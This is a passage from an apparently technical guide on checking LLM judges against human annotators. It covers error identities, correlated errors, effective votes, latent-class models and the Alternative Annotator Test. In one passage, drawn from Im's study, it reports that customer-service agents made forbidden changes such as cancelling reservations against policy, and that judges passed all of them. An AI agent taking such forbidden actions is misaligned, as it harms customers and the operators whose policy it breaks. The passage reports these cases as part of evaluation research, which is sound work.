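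Choosing a judge by its agreement with one annotator can also lead a team to pick the worse judge. A perfect judge would agree with this annotator on 95% of claims, while a judge that repeated all the annotator's mistakes and made no others would agree on 100%. A team that adjusts its prompt to maximise agreement with one person is partly training the judge to make that person's mistakes.

Labelling more claims doesn't narrow the range. If the annotator labelled all 2,000, the group would know *D* almost exactly, but the judge's error rate would still be uncertain by ten percentage points. The 5% is itself an assumption, and having the annotator relabel some claims wouldn't fully test it, because that would reveal the annotator's lapses but not their consistent mistakes.

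The same problem affects the group's headline figure. The annotator passed 68% of the audited claims. The true share of claims in the sample with sufficient evidence is 63% if all 10 mistakes were claims that the annotator wrongly passed, and 73% if all 10 were wrongly rejected.

### Three proportions and five unknowns

The audit alone cannot determine the annotator's error rate. Its four counts must add up to 200, so they give only three independent proportions. Those proportions depend on five unknowns: the true share of sufficient claims, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the annotator's sensitivity and specificity. This assumes that the two raters' mistakes are independent given a claim's true label. Without that assumption, there are seven unknowns, because the group also needs the rate of shared errors among the sufficient claims and the rate among the insufficient ones.

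With more unknowns than equations, many different explanations fit the data equally well. Each column below reproduces the group's counts of 130, 10, 6 and 54 exactly:

| | The annotator is always right | The judge is always right | Both wrongly passed the same 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with sufficient evidence | 68% | 70% | 63% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 100% | 73% |
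| Annotator's sensitivity | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Annotator's specificity | 100% | 90% | 86% |
| **Judge's error rate** | **8%** | **0%** | **13%** |

In the last column, the annotator is right in all 16 disagreements, and the judge misses more than a quarter of the unsupported claims. The four counts give no reason to prefer one column over another. The group needs outside information, such as a third rater's labels, which can provide enough equations to solve for the error rates if all three raters err independently.

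The group can answer some questions without knowing the judge's error rates. For example, when it compares two AI agents, the better one scores higher as long as the judge's Youden's *J* is positive and the same for both. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, that with yes-or-no scoring and under mild assumptions, even a weak judge's scores can be enough to identify the true ranking of the systems. With three or more possible scores, the ranking is not identifiable without further knowledge. The group could therefore be fairly confident about which of two agents supports its claims better without knowing what share of either agent's claims has sufficient evidence.

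### Why a person and a judge make the same mistakes

People and models err together often enough that the upper end of the range matters in practice. They read the same passages against the same criterion, and some passages mislead both. For example, a hurried annotator and a judge can both miss that a source lacks one of the claim's qualifiers.

A badly chosen question makes the judge and the annotator share errors on a larger scale. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted while working in a team. Its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalized agents for repeating a teammate's error even when they were correctly reporting it. Three capable models reproduced the problem when scored in the same way. An annotator who answered the same question literally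 would have made the same errors, and the audit would have shown excellent agreement.

Raters can also agree by relying on the same shortcut. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges blind to the property they were supposed to assess still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. Part of an agreement rate may therefore come from features that happen to accompany the right answer, such as a confident tone or an official-looking citation.

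### The same judge with different annotators

The result of an audit depends on who does the labelling as well as on the judge. A small check on sufficiency by Xu and colleagues shows how much the choice of annotator can matter. An automated judge had labelled how fully coding agents' reports supported the answers to 403 questions about the agents' work. Two people then independently labelled 45 of the questions.

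| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as the judge | 82% | 71% |
| Kappa with the judge | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Disagreements classed as "judge stricter" | 5 | 11 |
| Disagreements classed as "judge more lenient" | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.45 | 0.001 |

Xu and colleagues would have found no clear difference in strictness if they had used only annotator 1, but strong evidence that the judge was too strict if they had used only annotator 2. The two annotators agreed with each other on 71% of the items, no more often than annotator 2 agreed with the judge.

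The difference between the annotators would have affected Xu and colleagues' results. The judge had labelled 35 of the 45 items as partly supported. Annotator 1 considered 5 of those fully supported, and annotator 2 considered 11 fully supported. Xu and colleagues used such rates to re-estimate how much of the information that readers failed to recover was fully supported by the reports. The judge's labels gave 3.4%, and the average of the two annotators' rates gave 7.0%. Using each annotator's rate separately gives about 6% for annotator 1 and 8% for annotator 2.

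The sample is too small to prove that annotator 2 is more lenient than annotator 1. Both annotators raised the same three items to "fully supported", annotator 1 raised two others, and annotator 2 raised eight others. If they were equally lenient, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about one time in nine. But a team with only one annotator could not have noticed that there was a difference to investigate.

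A larger audit raises the same difficulty. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three models judged whether each video's transcript, title and description supported the claim. Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims were judged unsupported, depending on the judge's strictness.

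Two annotators first labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello considered this high enough to go on with one annotator per claim, and then compared each judge with each person:

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95% | 94% | 90% |

GPT-5.2 disagreed with annotator 1 on 18 claims and with annotator 2 on 6. In 12 of the 18, GPT-5.2 rejected a claim that annotator 1 accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to its stricter treatment of overstated claims. Annotator 1's labels suggest that the high rate of unsupported claims that GPT-5.2 reported is inflated. By annotator 2's labels, however, GPT-5.2 missed one unsupported claim out of 46 and raised only five false alarms.

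The two annotators labelled different claims, so the gap may come from the samples as well as from the annotators. Each sample contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had passed and rejected, but one may still have had more borderline cases. Chance in drawing the claims is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, since it would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2's only about 1% of the time.

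The error identity applies to two annotators as well as to an annotator and a judge. The annotators disagreed on 12.2% of the 49 shared claims, so their error rates on those claims must add up to at least 12.2%, and at least one of them was wrong on 6% or more. GPT-5.2 disagreed with annotator 2 on only 5.9% of claims. If annotator 2 made mistakes at a rate similar to that in the shared sample, we can infer little about the model's own error rate from the 5.9%.

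### "The criterion is objective"

These problems might arise only when the criteria are vague. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a case with written rules. AI agents handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and a policy document specified which changes the agents could make to customers' records. Im and a product manager at the same organisation, who had no part in designing the study, independently labelled 120 of these episodes.

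Two annotators agreed on 84% of episodes about whether the agent had handled the task correctly, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed on only 65% about whether the agent had complied with the policy. They then met, settled on a more precise criterion for compliance and labelled it again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31, because both now called most episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

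After the meeting, the two people still disagreed on 26% of the episodes, so at least one of them must have been wrong on at least 13%. The sample deliberately included cases in which automated evaluators disagreed, so ordinary episodes may be easier. But both people had the same policy to consult and had just discussed how to apply it.

Even when an objective criterion guarantees that a correct label exists, a particular person may not find it, and people also make plain slips, as some of the TREC assessors did. Agreement on simple facts also doesn't carry over to judgments of sufficiency. In another audit by Xu and colleagues, two annotators agreed that all 285 questions could be answered. They agreed on whether the stored answer was correct for 99% of the questions, but on whether an answer had to contain exact details, such as a literal command or file name, for only 74%.

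### "The annotator is an expert"

Expertise should lower *e*<sub>H</sub> and so narrow the range. If the group's annotator were wrong on only 1% of claims, the judge's error rate would be between 7% and 9%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the group would need evidence for that 1%, and a chemistry qualification doesn't measure how accurately someone applies this criterion to 200 claims. The TREC assessors had professional training, yet the person who rechecked their disagreements with GPT-4o sided with the model more often than with them.

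Experts also miss errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with specialists in appraising research on microbes and cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those four, a miscalculated percentage, and three that the evaluator had missed, so each found four of the seven. Scored against the evaluator's list alone, GPT-5 would have had one correct detection, three misses and three false alarms.

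More generally, as the judge gets more accurate, the annotator's mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements between them. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of claims, the annotator is wrong on 5%, and they are never wrong about the same claim. They will disagree on 6% of claims, and the annotator will be wrong in five out of six of those disagreements. The same paper found that most of the models' ratings matched the expert consensus or were one level away from it. For a judge that good, counting every disagreement with one expert as the judge's error could greatly overstate its error rate.

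### "Other models agree with the judge"

Teams often use a second model to confirm the judge because it is far cheaper than a second expert. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) relied on models alone for this in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*. Their method stops a language model once its partial answer contains enough information. They labelled a partial answer sufficient if it ended at a sentence boundary and gave the same result as the completed answer. To validate this label "without human annotation", they asked GPT-4o whether 500 partial answers from each of three collections were sufficient, and it agreed with their label in 82% to 87% of cases.

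They then checked GPT-4o against two other models, which agreed with it in 72% to 85% of cases, and concluded that the concept of sufficiency was robust across model families. By the error identity, a disagreement rate of 15% to 28% means that GPT-4o's error rate and the other model's add up to at least that much. Three people rated 50 answers in the study for completeness and correctness, but nobody checked the sufficiency labels.

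Even very high agreement between models would be hard to interpret. Two models disagree rarely if both are nearly always right, and they also disagree rarely if they make the same mistakes. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, offer a way to compare the two possibilities, because they had both models and people label responses to requests for help with research misconduct. The judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each response complied or refused:

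| Comparison | Responses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 20,548 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 and the human consensus | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the human consensus | 1,000 | 0.87 |
| Pairs of human annotators | 1,000 | 0.85 to 0.89 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with people. The comparison is inexact because the people labelled a stratified sample, whose mix of responses may have differed from that of the full set. If chance agreement was about the same in the sample and the full set, the judges departed from the human consensus on roughly 9% and 8% of responses. If those departures had been unrelated, the judges would have disagreed with each other on about 16% of responses. They disagreed on only 3.7%, which implies that they shared about four in five of their departures.

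When both judges differ from the human annotators in the same way, the annotators may be wrong. These two judges also matched people about as well as people matched one another, so either might reasonably stand in for one human annotator on this task. But using both provides much less information than using two people whose mistakes are unrelated.

Researchers express this loss as a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent raters that would be worth as much as the panel. If *k* raters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the usual formula is

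effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Based on which answers they got wrong, the 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes. In the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, at which even an unlimited number of judges would supply only 2.1 effective votes.

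Li and colleagues also compared the spread of the panel's answers with the spread among the many people who had labelled each question. By that measure, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels, and adding judges indefinitely would raise the upper figure only to about 4.0. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, a panel of nine did no better. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between that panel and one with independent errors, even when they used the correct answers.

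The pattern also appears in the grading of research papers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) compared up to eight model reviewers with the human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Their pooled comments missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. None of the six remedies Mueller tried, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, restored independent judgement while also improving the scores.

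One response is to give less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, as Podkopaev (2026) recommends in the Amazon Science article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* Agreement between such judges is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on an evenly balanced set of claims. If they err independently and both answer "sufficient", the odds that they are right are 81 to 1. If the second always copies the first, the odds are only 9 to 1.

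In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three raters in which a method that assumes independence gives almost all the probability to one label when the evidence favours the other, even though it has each rater's accuracy exactly right. They also prove that such a method can keep making errors at a fixed rate however many judges it combines, even when each judge is better than chance. Their alternative, which models the dependence between judges, did better than the classical methods on three real datasets.

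However, high correlation between judges' outputs does not by itself show that they share errors. Three perfect judges would always give the same verdict, and it would be a mistake to discount two of them for agreeing. Without trusted labels, a statistical method must rely on assumptions about how the judges behave to separate agreement on the truth from agreement on an error. The group would then need a reason to believe those assumptions hold for its own judges and claims.

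Models' shared errors also often lean in one direction. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote of such judges will usually pass an invalid item, and the near-unanimous result will look like strong support for it.

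A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence that it is accurate. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding human labels, because they carry human bias, and instead testing whether a judge's choices obey the axioms of rational choice. This test can expose an incoherent judge, but a coherent judge can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), one small judge gave the same score every time on 97% of responses and another did so on 92%, but the more consistent judge tracked human ratings less closely.

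Im's study shows that a judge can be consistent without being correct. Its main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, repeated its verdict on 98.2% of 2,160 episodes but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. The benchmark scores episodes with a program that compares the final customer records with a stored correct answer. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the program failed.

The program was sometimes wrong too. Im used the settled human labels for the 120 episodes to estimate error rates for the whole set. On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the judge was wrong about 42% of the time and the program about 18%. The two disagreed on about 44% of episodes, so by the error identity they were both wrong on about (42 + 18 − 44) / 2 = 8% of episodes, even though they worked from different information.

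In 11 episodes, according to the human labels, the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. The judge passed all 11, perhaps because the conversations ended politely. A second version of the judge, with the full policy in its prompt, also passed all 11. A team that used one version to confirm the other would have found perfect agreement on these episodes, even though both versions were wrong about every one. A stronger model without the policy in its prompt passed 6 of the 11. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

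A team may still be justified in using a model in place of a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding when. The test leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one does. Across ten datasets and six models, some models passed on some tasks. The research group can't run this test on its own audit, because leaving out its only annotator would leave nobody to compare the judge with.

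## What a second annotator adds

Suppose the research group pays a second annotator to label the same 200 claims, which takes about 20 more hours. The two annotators give the same label to 85% of the claims. The judge agrees with the first annotator on 92%, as before, and with the second on 88%. The group can now see that the judge disagrees with each annotator less often than the annotators disagree with each other.

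### How to run the study

Both annotators need the same claims, passages and criterion, and should follow the instructions the judge received. If the second annotator has a different guide or knows less about the subject, the annotators' disagreements may have little to do with the criterion. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI systems that refine scientific hypotheses, gave two human raters the exact prompt it had given the judge. Neither rater saw the other's labels or the judge's. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) used a labelling guide that barred annotators from sharing their scores until the round had closed.

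The group should calculate agreement from these first labels, before the annotators discuss them. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also lets one person persuade the other. For example, three experts rated the machine-written news summaries in SummEval in two rounds, and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The lower figure better reflects how consistently people apply the written instructions on their own.

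*Tiny Moves* also reported agreement for every pair of raters, and the group should do the same. If it published only the judge's average agreement with the two annotators, readers couldn't tell whether the judge agreed with both about equally or much more with one.

Low agreement between the annotators suggests that the criterion needs revision. If two qualified people can't apply it consistently, adjusting the judge's prompt to match one of them won't fix the criterion. Their disagreement also shows how noisy the reference labels are. At a disagreement rate of 15%, at least one of the group's annotators must be wrong on 7.5% or more of the claims.

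The second annotator also helps the group decide how much agreement to expect from a good judge. If both people were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, a 15% disagreement rate would mean that each was wrong on about 8% of claims. A perfect judge would then agree with each of them on about 92% of claims, which is more than the 85% on which they agree with each other.

### One hundred extra labels

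Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, show how a team can strengthen a single-annotator audit by adding a second annotator. They studied how 14 models respond when a user challenges an answer, for example by saying "That's completely false." A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 32,340 responses. One expert used the judge's codebook to label a stratified random sample of 320. A second expert then labelled 100 of those in a single round, without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

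| What the label describes | Judge and first expert (320 responses) | The two experts (100 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the original claim | 71%, kappa 0.52 | 69%, kappa 0.54 |
| Whom the model treated as the authority | 91%, kappa 0.78 | 82%, kappa 0.56 |
| How it handled the disagreement socially | 87%, kappa 0.72 | 89%, kappa 0.69 |
| What support it offered | 80%, kappa 0.67 | 70%, kappa 0.52 |
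| Whether it apologised | 97%, kappa 0.94 | 97%, kappa 0.91 |

The judge did worst on the first label, which records whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Its kappa there was 0.52, but the two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, so Alnasser and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between the categories. With only one expert, the low kappa would have looked like a weakness of the judge.

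That conclusion is only partly right, because the two kappas come from different sets of responses. The experts gave the same claim label to 69 of the 100 responses they shared, and the judge matched their label on only 31 of those (45%). On the 31 responses where the experts disagreed, the judge could match at most one of them. Its average agreement with the experts across all 100 responses was therefore at most 46.5%, compared with 69% between the experts. On this label, the judge was clearly a worse rater than a second expert.

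Broader categories remove most of the problem. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67, and the judge matched the experts' shared label in 85% of cases. The finding that models kept at least a modified version of their claim in 83% of responses is therefore more reliable than the finding that they fully maintained it in 65%. Detecting this difference in reliability required the second expert's 100 labels.

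### Solving for three error rates

The research group's second annotator labelled all 200 claims, so the group can count how often each rater disagreed with the other two:

| Who gave a different label from the other two | Claims |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 165 |
| The judge | 5 |
| The first annotator | 11 |
| The second annotator | 19 |

The judge and the first annotator disagree on 5 + 11 = 16 claims (8%), the judge and the second annotator on 24 (12%), and the two annotators on 30 (15%).

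Under two assumptions, these three rates are enough to calculate how often each rater is wrong. The first is that the raters make their mistakes independently. The second is that each rater's mistakes are symmetric, meaning that the rater is as likely to reject a sufficient claim as to pass an insufficient one. If two raters with error rates *a* and *b* make independent mistakes, both are wrong on a share *ab* of the claims, and the error identity becomes

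*d* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

Doubling both sides and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 2*d* = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*)

There is one such equation for each pair:

(1 − 2*e*<sub>J</sub>)(1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>) = 0.84

(1 − 2*e*<sub>J</sub>)(1 − 2*e*<sub>2</sub>) = 0.76

(1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − 2*e*<sub>2</sub>) = 0.70

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the judge's error rate:

(1 − 2*e*<sub>J</sub>)² = 0.84 × 0.76 / 0.70 = 0.912

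If the judge is right more often than wrong, 1 − 2*e*<sub>J</sub> is 0.955 and the judge's error rate is about 2%. Putting that back into the first two equations gives error rates of about 6% for the first annotator and 10% for the second.

On these assumptions, the original audit made the judge look much worse than it is. The first annotator would be wrong in about 12 of the 16 disagreements with the judge.

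The estimate of the judge's error rate is imprecise, however, because it depends heavily on the five claims on which the judge disagreed with both annotators. If there had been ten such claims and the other two counts had stayed the same, the estimate would have been about 5%. With only one, the formula would have given an error rate slightly below zero, which is impossible.

### The general model and shared errors

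Real mistakes are rarely symmetric, since a lenient rater mostly errs by passing insufficient claims. Dawid and Skene published a more general model in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it as estimating the true labels together with each rater's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each label to items of each true class. With two labels, this matrix comes down to sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*). If a share *x* of claims have sufficient evidence, the probability that all three raters pass a claim is

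*x* · *Se*<sub>J</sub> · *Se*<sub>1</sub> · *Se*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *x*)(1 − *Sp*<sub>J</sub>)(1 − *Sp*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *Sp*<sub>2</sub>)

The other seven patterns of labels have similar expressions. Because the eight proportions add up to 1, only seven of the equations are independent, which is just enough for the seven unknowns. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the values that make the observed labels most probable.

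Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they label two groups of items with different true shares. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, which uses the method to assess tests for a tapeworm, gives the general condition as

*S* ≥ *R* / (2<sup>*R* − 1</sup> − 1)

where *S* is the number of groups and *R* the number of raters. Two raters need two groups, and three raters need only one. The research group could therefore try this with its first annotator alone by comparing claims from two AI agents. But each rater's sensitivity and specificity would have to be the same for both agents, which is doubtful if the judge favours outputs from its own model family.

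All these methods, in their basic form, assume independent mistakes. In the group's solution, all three raters would be wrong together on only about one claim in 7,000. That is hard to believe when they all read the same passages. Each column below reproduces the counts of 165, 5, 11 and 19:

| Error rate | Independent mistakes | The judge is always right | The second annotator is always right | 5% of claims mislead everyone |
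|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| First annotator | 6% | 8% | 15% | 11% |
| Second annotator | 10% | 12% | 0% | 15% |

In the last column, all three raters are wrong on 10 of the 200 claims and make independent mistakes on the rest. Because the raters agree on those 10 claims, the three-rater formula underestimates each rater's error rate by about five points. When only two raters share a mistake, the formula overestimates the third rater's error rate. The second annotator therefore looks worse than they are if the judge and the first annotator share mistakes, and the judge looks worse than it is if the two annotators do.

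Veterinary researchers have met the same problem with blood tests. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* treats two antibody tests for a disease of sheep and goats as dependent because both measure the same biological process, and it adds terms to the model for this dependence. The research group would have trouble doing the same, because it needs all seven of its equations for the existing unknowns and each extra term adds another unknown. It would need more raters or assumptions about how often the errors coincide. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates always depend to some extent on the model chosen.

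The Dawid–Skene model can do worse than a majority vote when errors are strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, its combined labels were less accurate than a majority vote on one of four datasets. The model also assumes that every item belongs to a definite class, but support for a claim comes in degrees. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when the true quality is continuous, the model loses accuracy by an amount that doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

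The 2% therefore gives the group a reason to doubt that the judge is wrong on 8% of claims, but they shouldn't report 2% as the judge's error rate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) recommend estimating accuracy and shared mistakes from a small set of trusted examples. Someone has to establish the correct labels for those examples.

### "The judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other"

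Teams that have several annotators often defend a judge with this claim. It's a reasonable standard, but only if they compare like with like.

Suppose three annotators and a judge each make independent, symmetric mistakes on 10% of claims. Any two of them agree on 82% of claims. The majority vote of the three annotators is wrong on only 2.8%, because one person's mistake is usually outvoted, so the judge agrees with the majority on 88%. If a team compared that 88% with the 82% agreement between pairs of annotators, the judge would look better than the annotators, even though it is equally accurate. If the team instead compared each annotator with a majority that includes that annotator's own vote, the annotators would score 91% and the judge would look worse.

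*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect with three human coders per text. Scoring models against the coders' majority vote instead of against the individual coders raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average.

The effect was probably larger in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*. Abeliuk and colleagues tested whether chatbots give different advice to people with different Chilean names, and used model judges to score how technical and how helpful each response was. Three people also scored each of 198 responses. The judges' rank correlation with the average of the three people's scores was well above the correlation between individual people. Abeliuk and colleagues note that this is probably because averaging smooths out individual noise.

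A standard formula gives a rough estimate of how much difference the averaging made. If people's scores are equally reliable and their noise is independent, the judge's correlation with one person is about

*r*<sub>one</sub> = *r*<sub>average</sub> × √( (1 + 2*r*) / 3 )

where *r* is the correlation between two people.

| | Technicality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and the average of three people | 0.56 | 0.42 |
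| Judge and one person (estimated) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Two people | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Averaging accounts for more than half of the judges' apparent lead on both scales. The remaining lead also overstates the judges' performance, because Abeliuk and colleagues reported the judge that matched the human scores best on each scale. Outperforming people who barely agree about helpfulness is also weak evidence that a judge can measure it.

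*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined three benchmarks on which judges often appeared to match or beat people. It made the comparison fair by comparing raters in pairs and giving people a matched baseline, and people then led overall on all three.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge of scientific validity reached a kappa of 0.82 against the combined labels of five experts. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the study counts the judge as within the human range. But the judge was at the bottom of that range even with the advantage of being compared with combined labels. The study also reports the judge's kappas with individual experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across its three kinds of score.

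*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a judge to identify rule violations in models' responses and compared it with individual people from the start. Two people labelled each of 90 responses, and the judge's kappa with them was within 0.05 of their kappa with each other. This is the right comparison, but a kappa from 90 items can easily be off by 0.15, so the judge could still be noticeably better or worse than a person.

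Even a convincing match only shows that the judge is about as good as another annotator from the same pool. In the example with three annotators, that would still mean an error rate of 10%. The choice of pool also matters, because people can agree with one another about the wrong thing. Narayanan found that one judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with a panel of experts and 0.04 with a panel of crowdworkers, although both panels were internally consistent.

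### A two-step test

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of comparison in turn. Three experts scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving each a 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 models did the same.

In the first step, a judge's scores must correlate at 0.80 or higher with the experts' average. This removes judges that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, but it doesn't detect a judge that is always too harsh. A judge could score every answer 0.3 points too low and still have a nearly perfect correlation.

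In the second step, Han and colleagues measure the judge's kappa with each of the three experts and average the results. They compare this average with the average kappa between experts, 0.801, and express the difference as a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. They call a judge "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1.

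Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both, including four super-consistent ones. Han and colleagues suggest that those four may make fewer mistakes than individual experts, or may miss subtleties over which experts reasonably disagree. The same two explanations apply to the research group's audit, in which the judge agrees with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other.

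The boundary between the categories is fragile. Three experts form only three pairs, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation well. One model with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, at 0.806, counts as human-like. Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z-score although its kappa, 0.798, is below the stated human average, so the published formula doesn't fully explain the scores. The average kappas are more informative than the categories.

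### The Alternative Annotator Test

The Alternative Annotator Test of Calderon and colleagues avoids the averaging problem by judging the model and a person against the same remaining people. It works as follows:

1. At least three annotators label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. The team leaves out one annotator. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the person left out.
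3. It counts how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often that person does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. It subtracts a *cost allowance* from the person's figure, because the judge is cheaper and faster. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The judge wins against that person if its figure is higher than the reduced one by a statistically significant margin.
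6. The team repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators that the judge beats, and the judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than the omitted annotator on 8, the annotator does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge's figure is 88% and the annotator's is 92%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the annotator's figure to 72%, and the judge wins easily. An allowance of 0.1 lowers it only to 82%. The judge's figure is still higher, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.09), so the judge doesn't win.

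The allowance can therefore determine the result. In a comparison of four models, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A team should choose the allowance before it sees the results and be able to justify accepting a loss of that size.

The research group could run the test with its two annotators, and its judge would outperform both. Calderon and colleagues advise against relying on only two, because leaving one out makes the other person's labels the standard. With three or more annotators, one person's habits have less influence.

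The test is also weak when most items have the same label. Experts gave 89% of the summaries in SummEval the top score for factual consistency, so a judge that always gave the top score would tie with the omitted expert on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels in such cases.

The test also can't detect a mistake that most of the annotators make. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, the best possible judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote, even where the majority is wrong.

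### Different annotators for different items

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is difficult when items take a long time to read. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people label different items, as long as each item has at least three human labels.

The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It replaces one of the three with the judge's label and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. If alpha among the human labels is 0.60, their disagreement (1 − alpha) is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

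In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. Omar and colleagues also checked the test on a real image collection with known labels, using 45 combinations of model and prompting method. It accepted eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

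Across 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of cases with the default prompting method and in 47% with each judge's best method. Results varied widely by task. For example, every judge passed on a collection of restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about persuasion. A team therefore can't assume that a judge will pass on sufficiency because it passed on another task. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when alpha among human annotators is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha falls below 0.1.

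### When only one expert is available

Calderon and colleagues propose a version of their test for teams that cannot find a second person with the right expertise. The one expert's labels become the reference, and the team recruits several non-experts to label the same items. The team then tests whether the judge matches the expert better than the non-experts do, after applying the usual cost allowance.

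If the research group's only qualified chemist had labelled the chemistry claims, the group could recruit three people without chemistry training to label the same ones. If the judge then passed the test, the group could justify using it instead of people without chemistry training for the remaining chemistry claims. But this version of the test treats the chemist's labels as correct, so it doesn't show how often the chemist is wrong.

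## What an adjudicated subset adds

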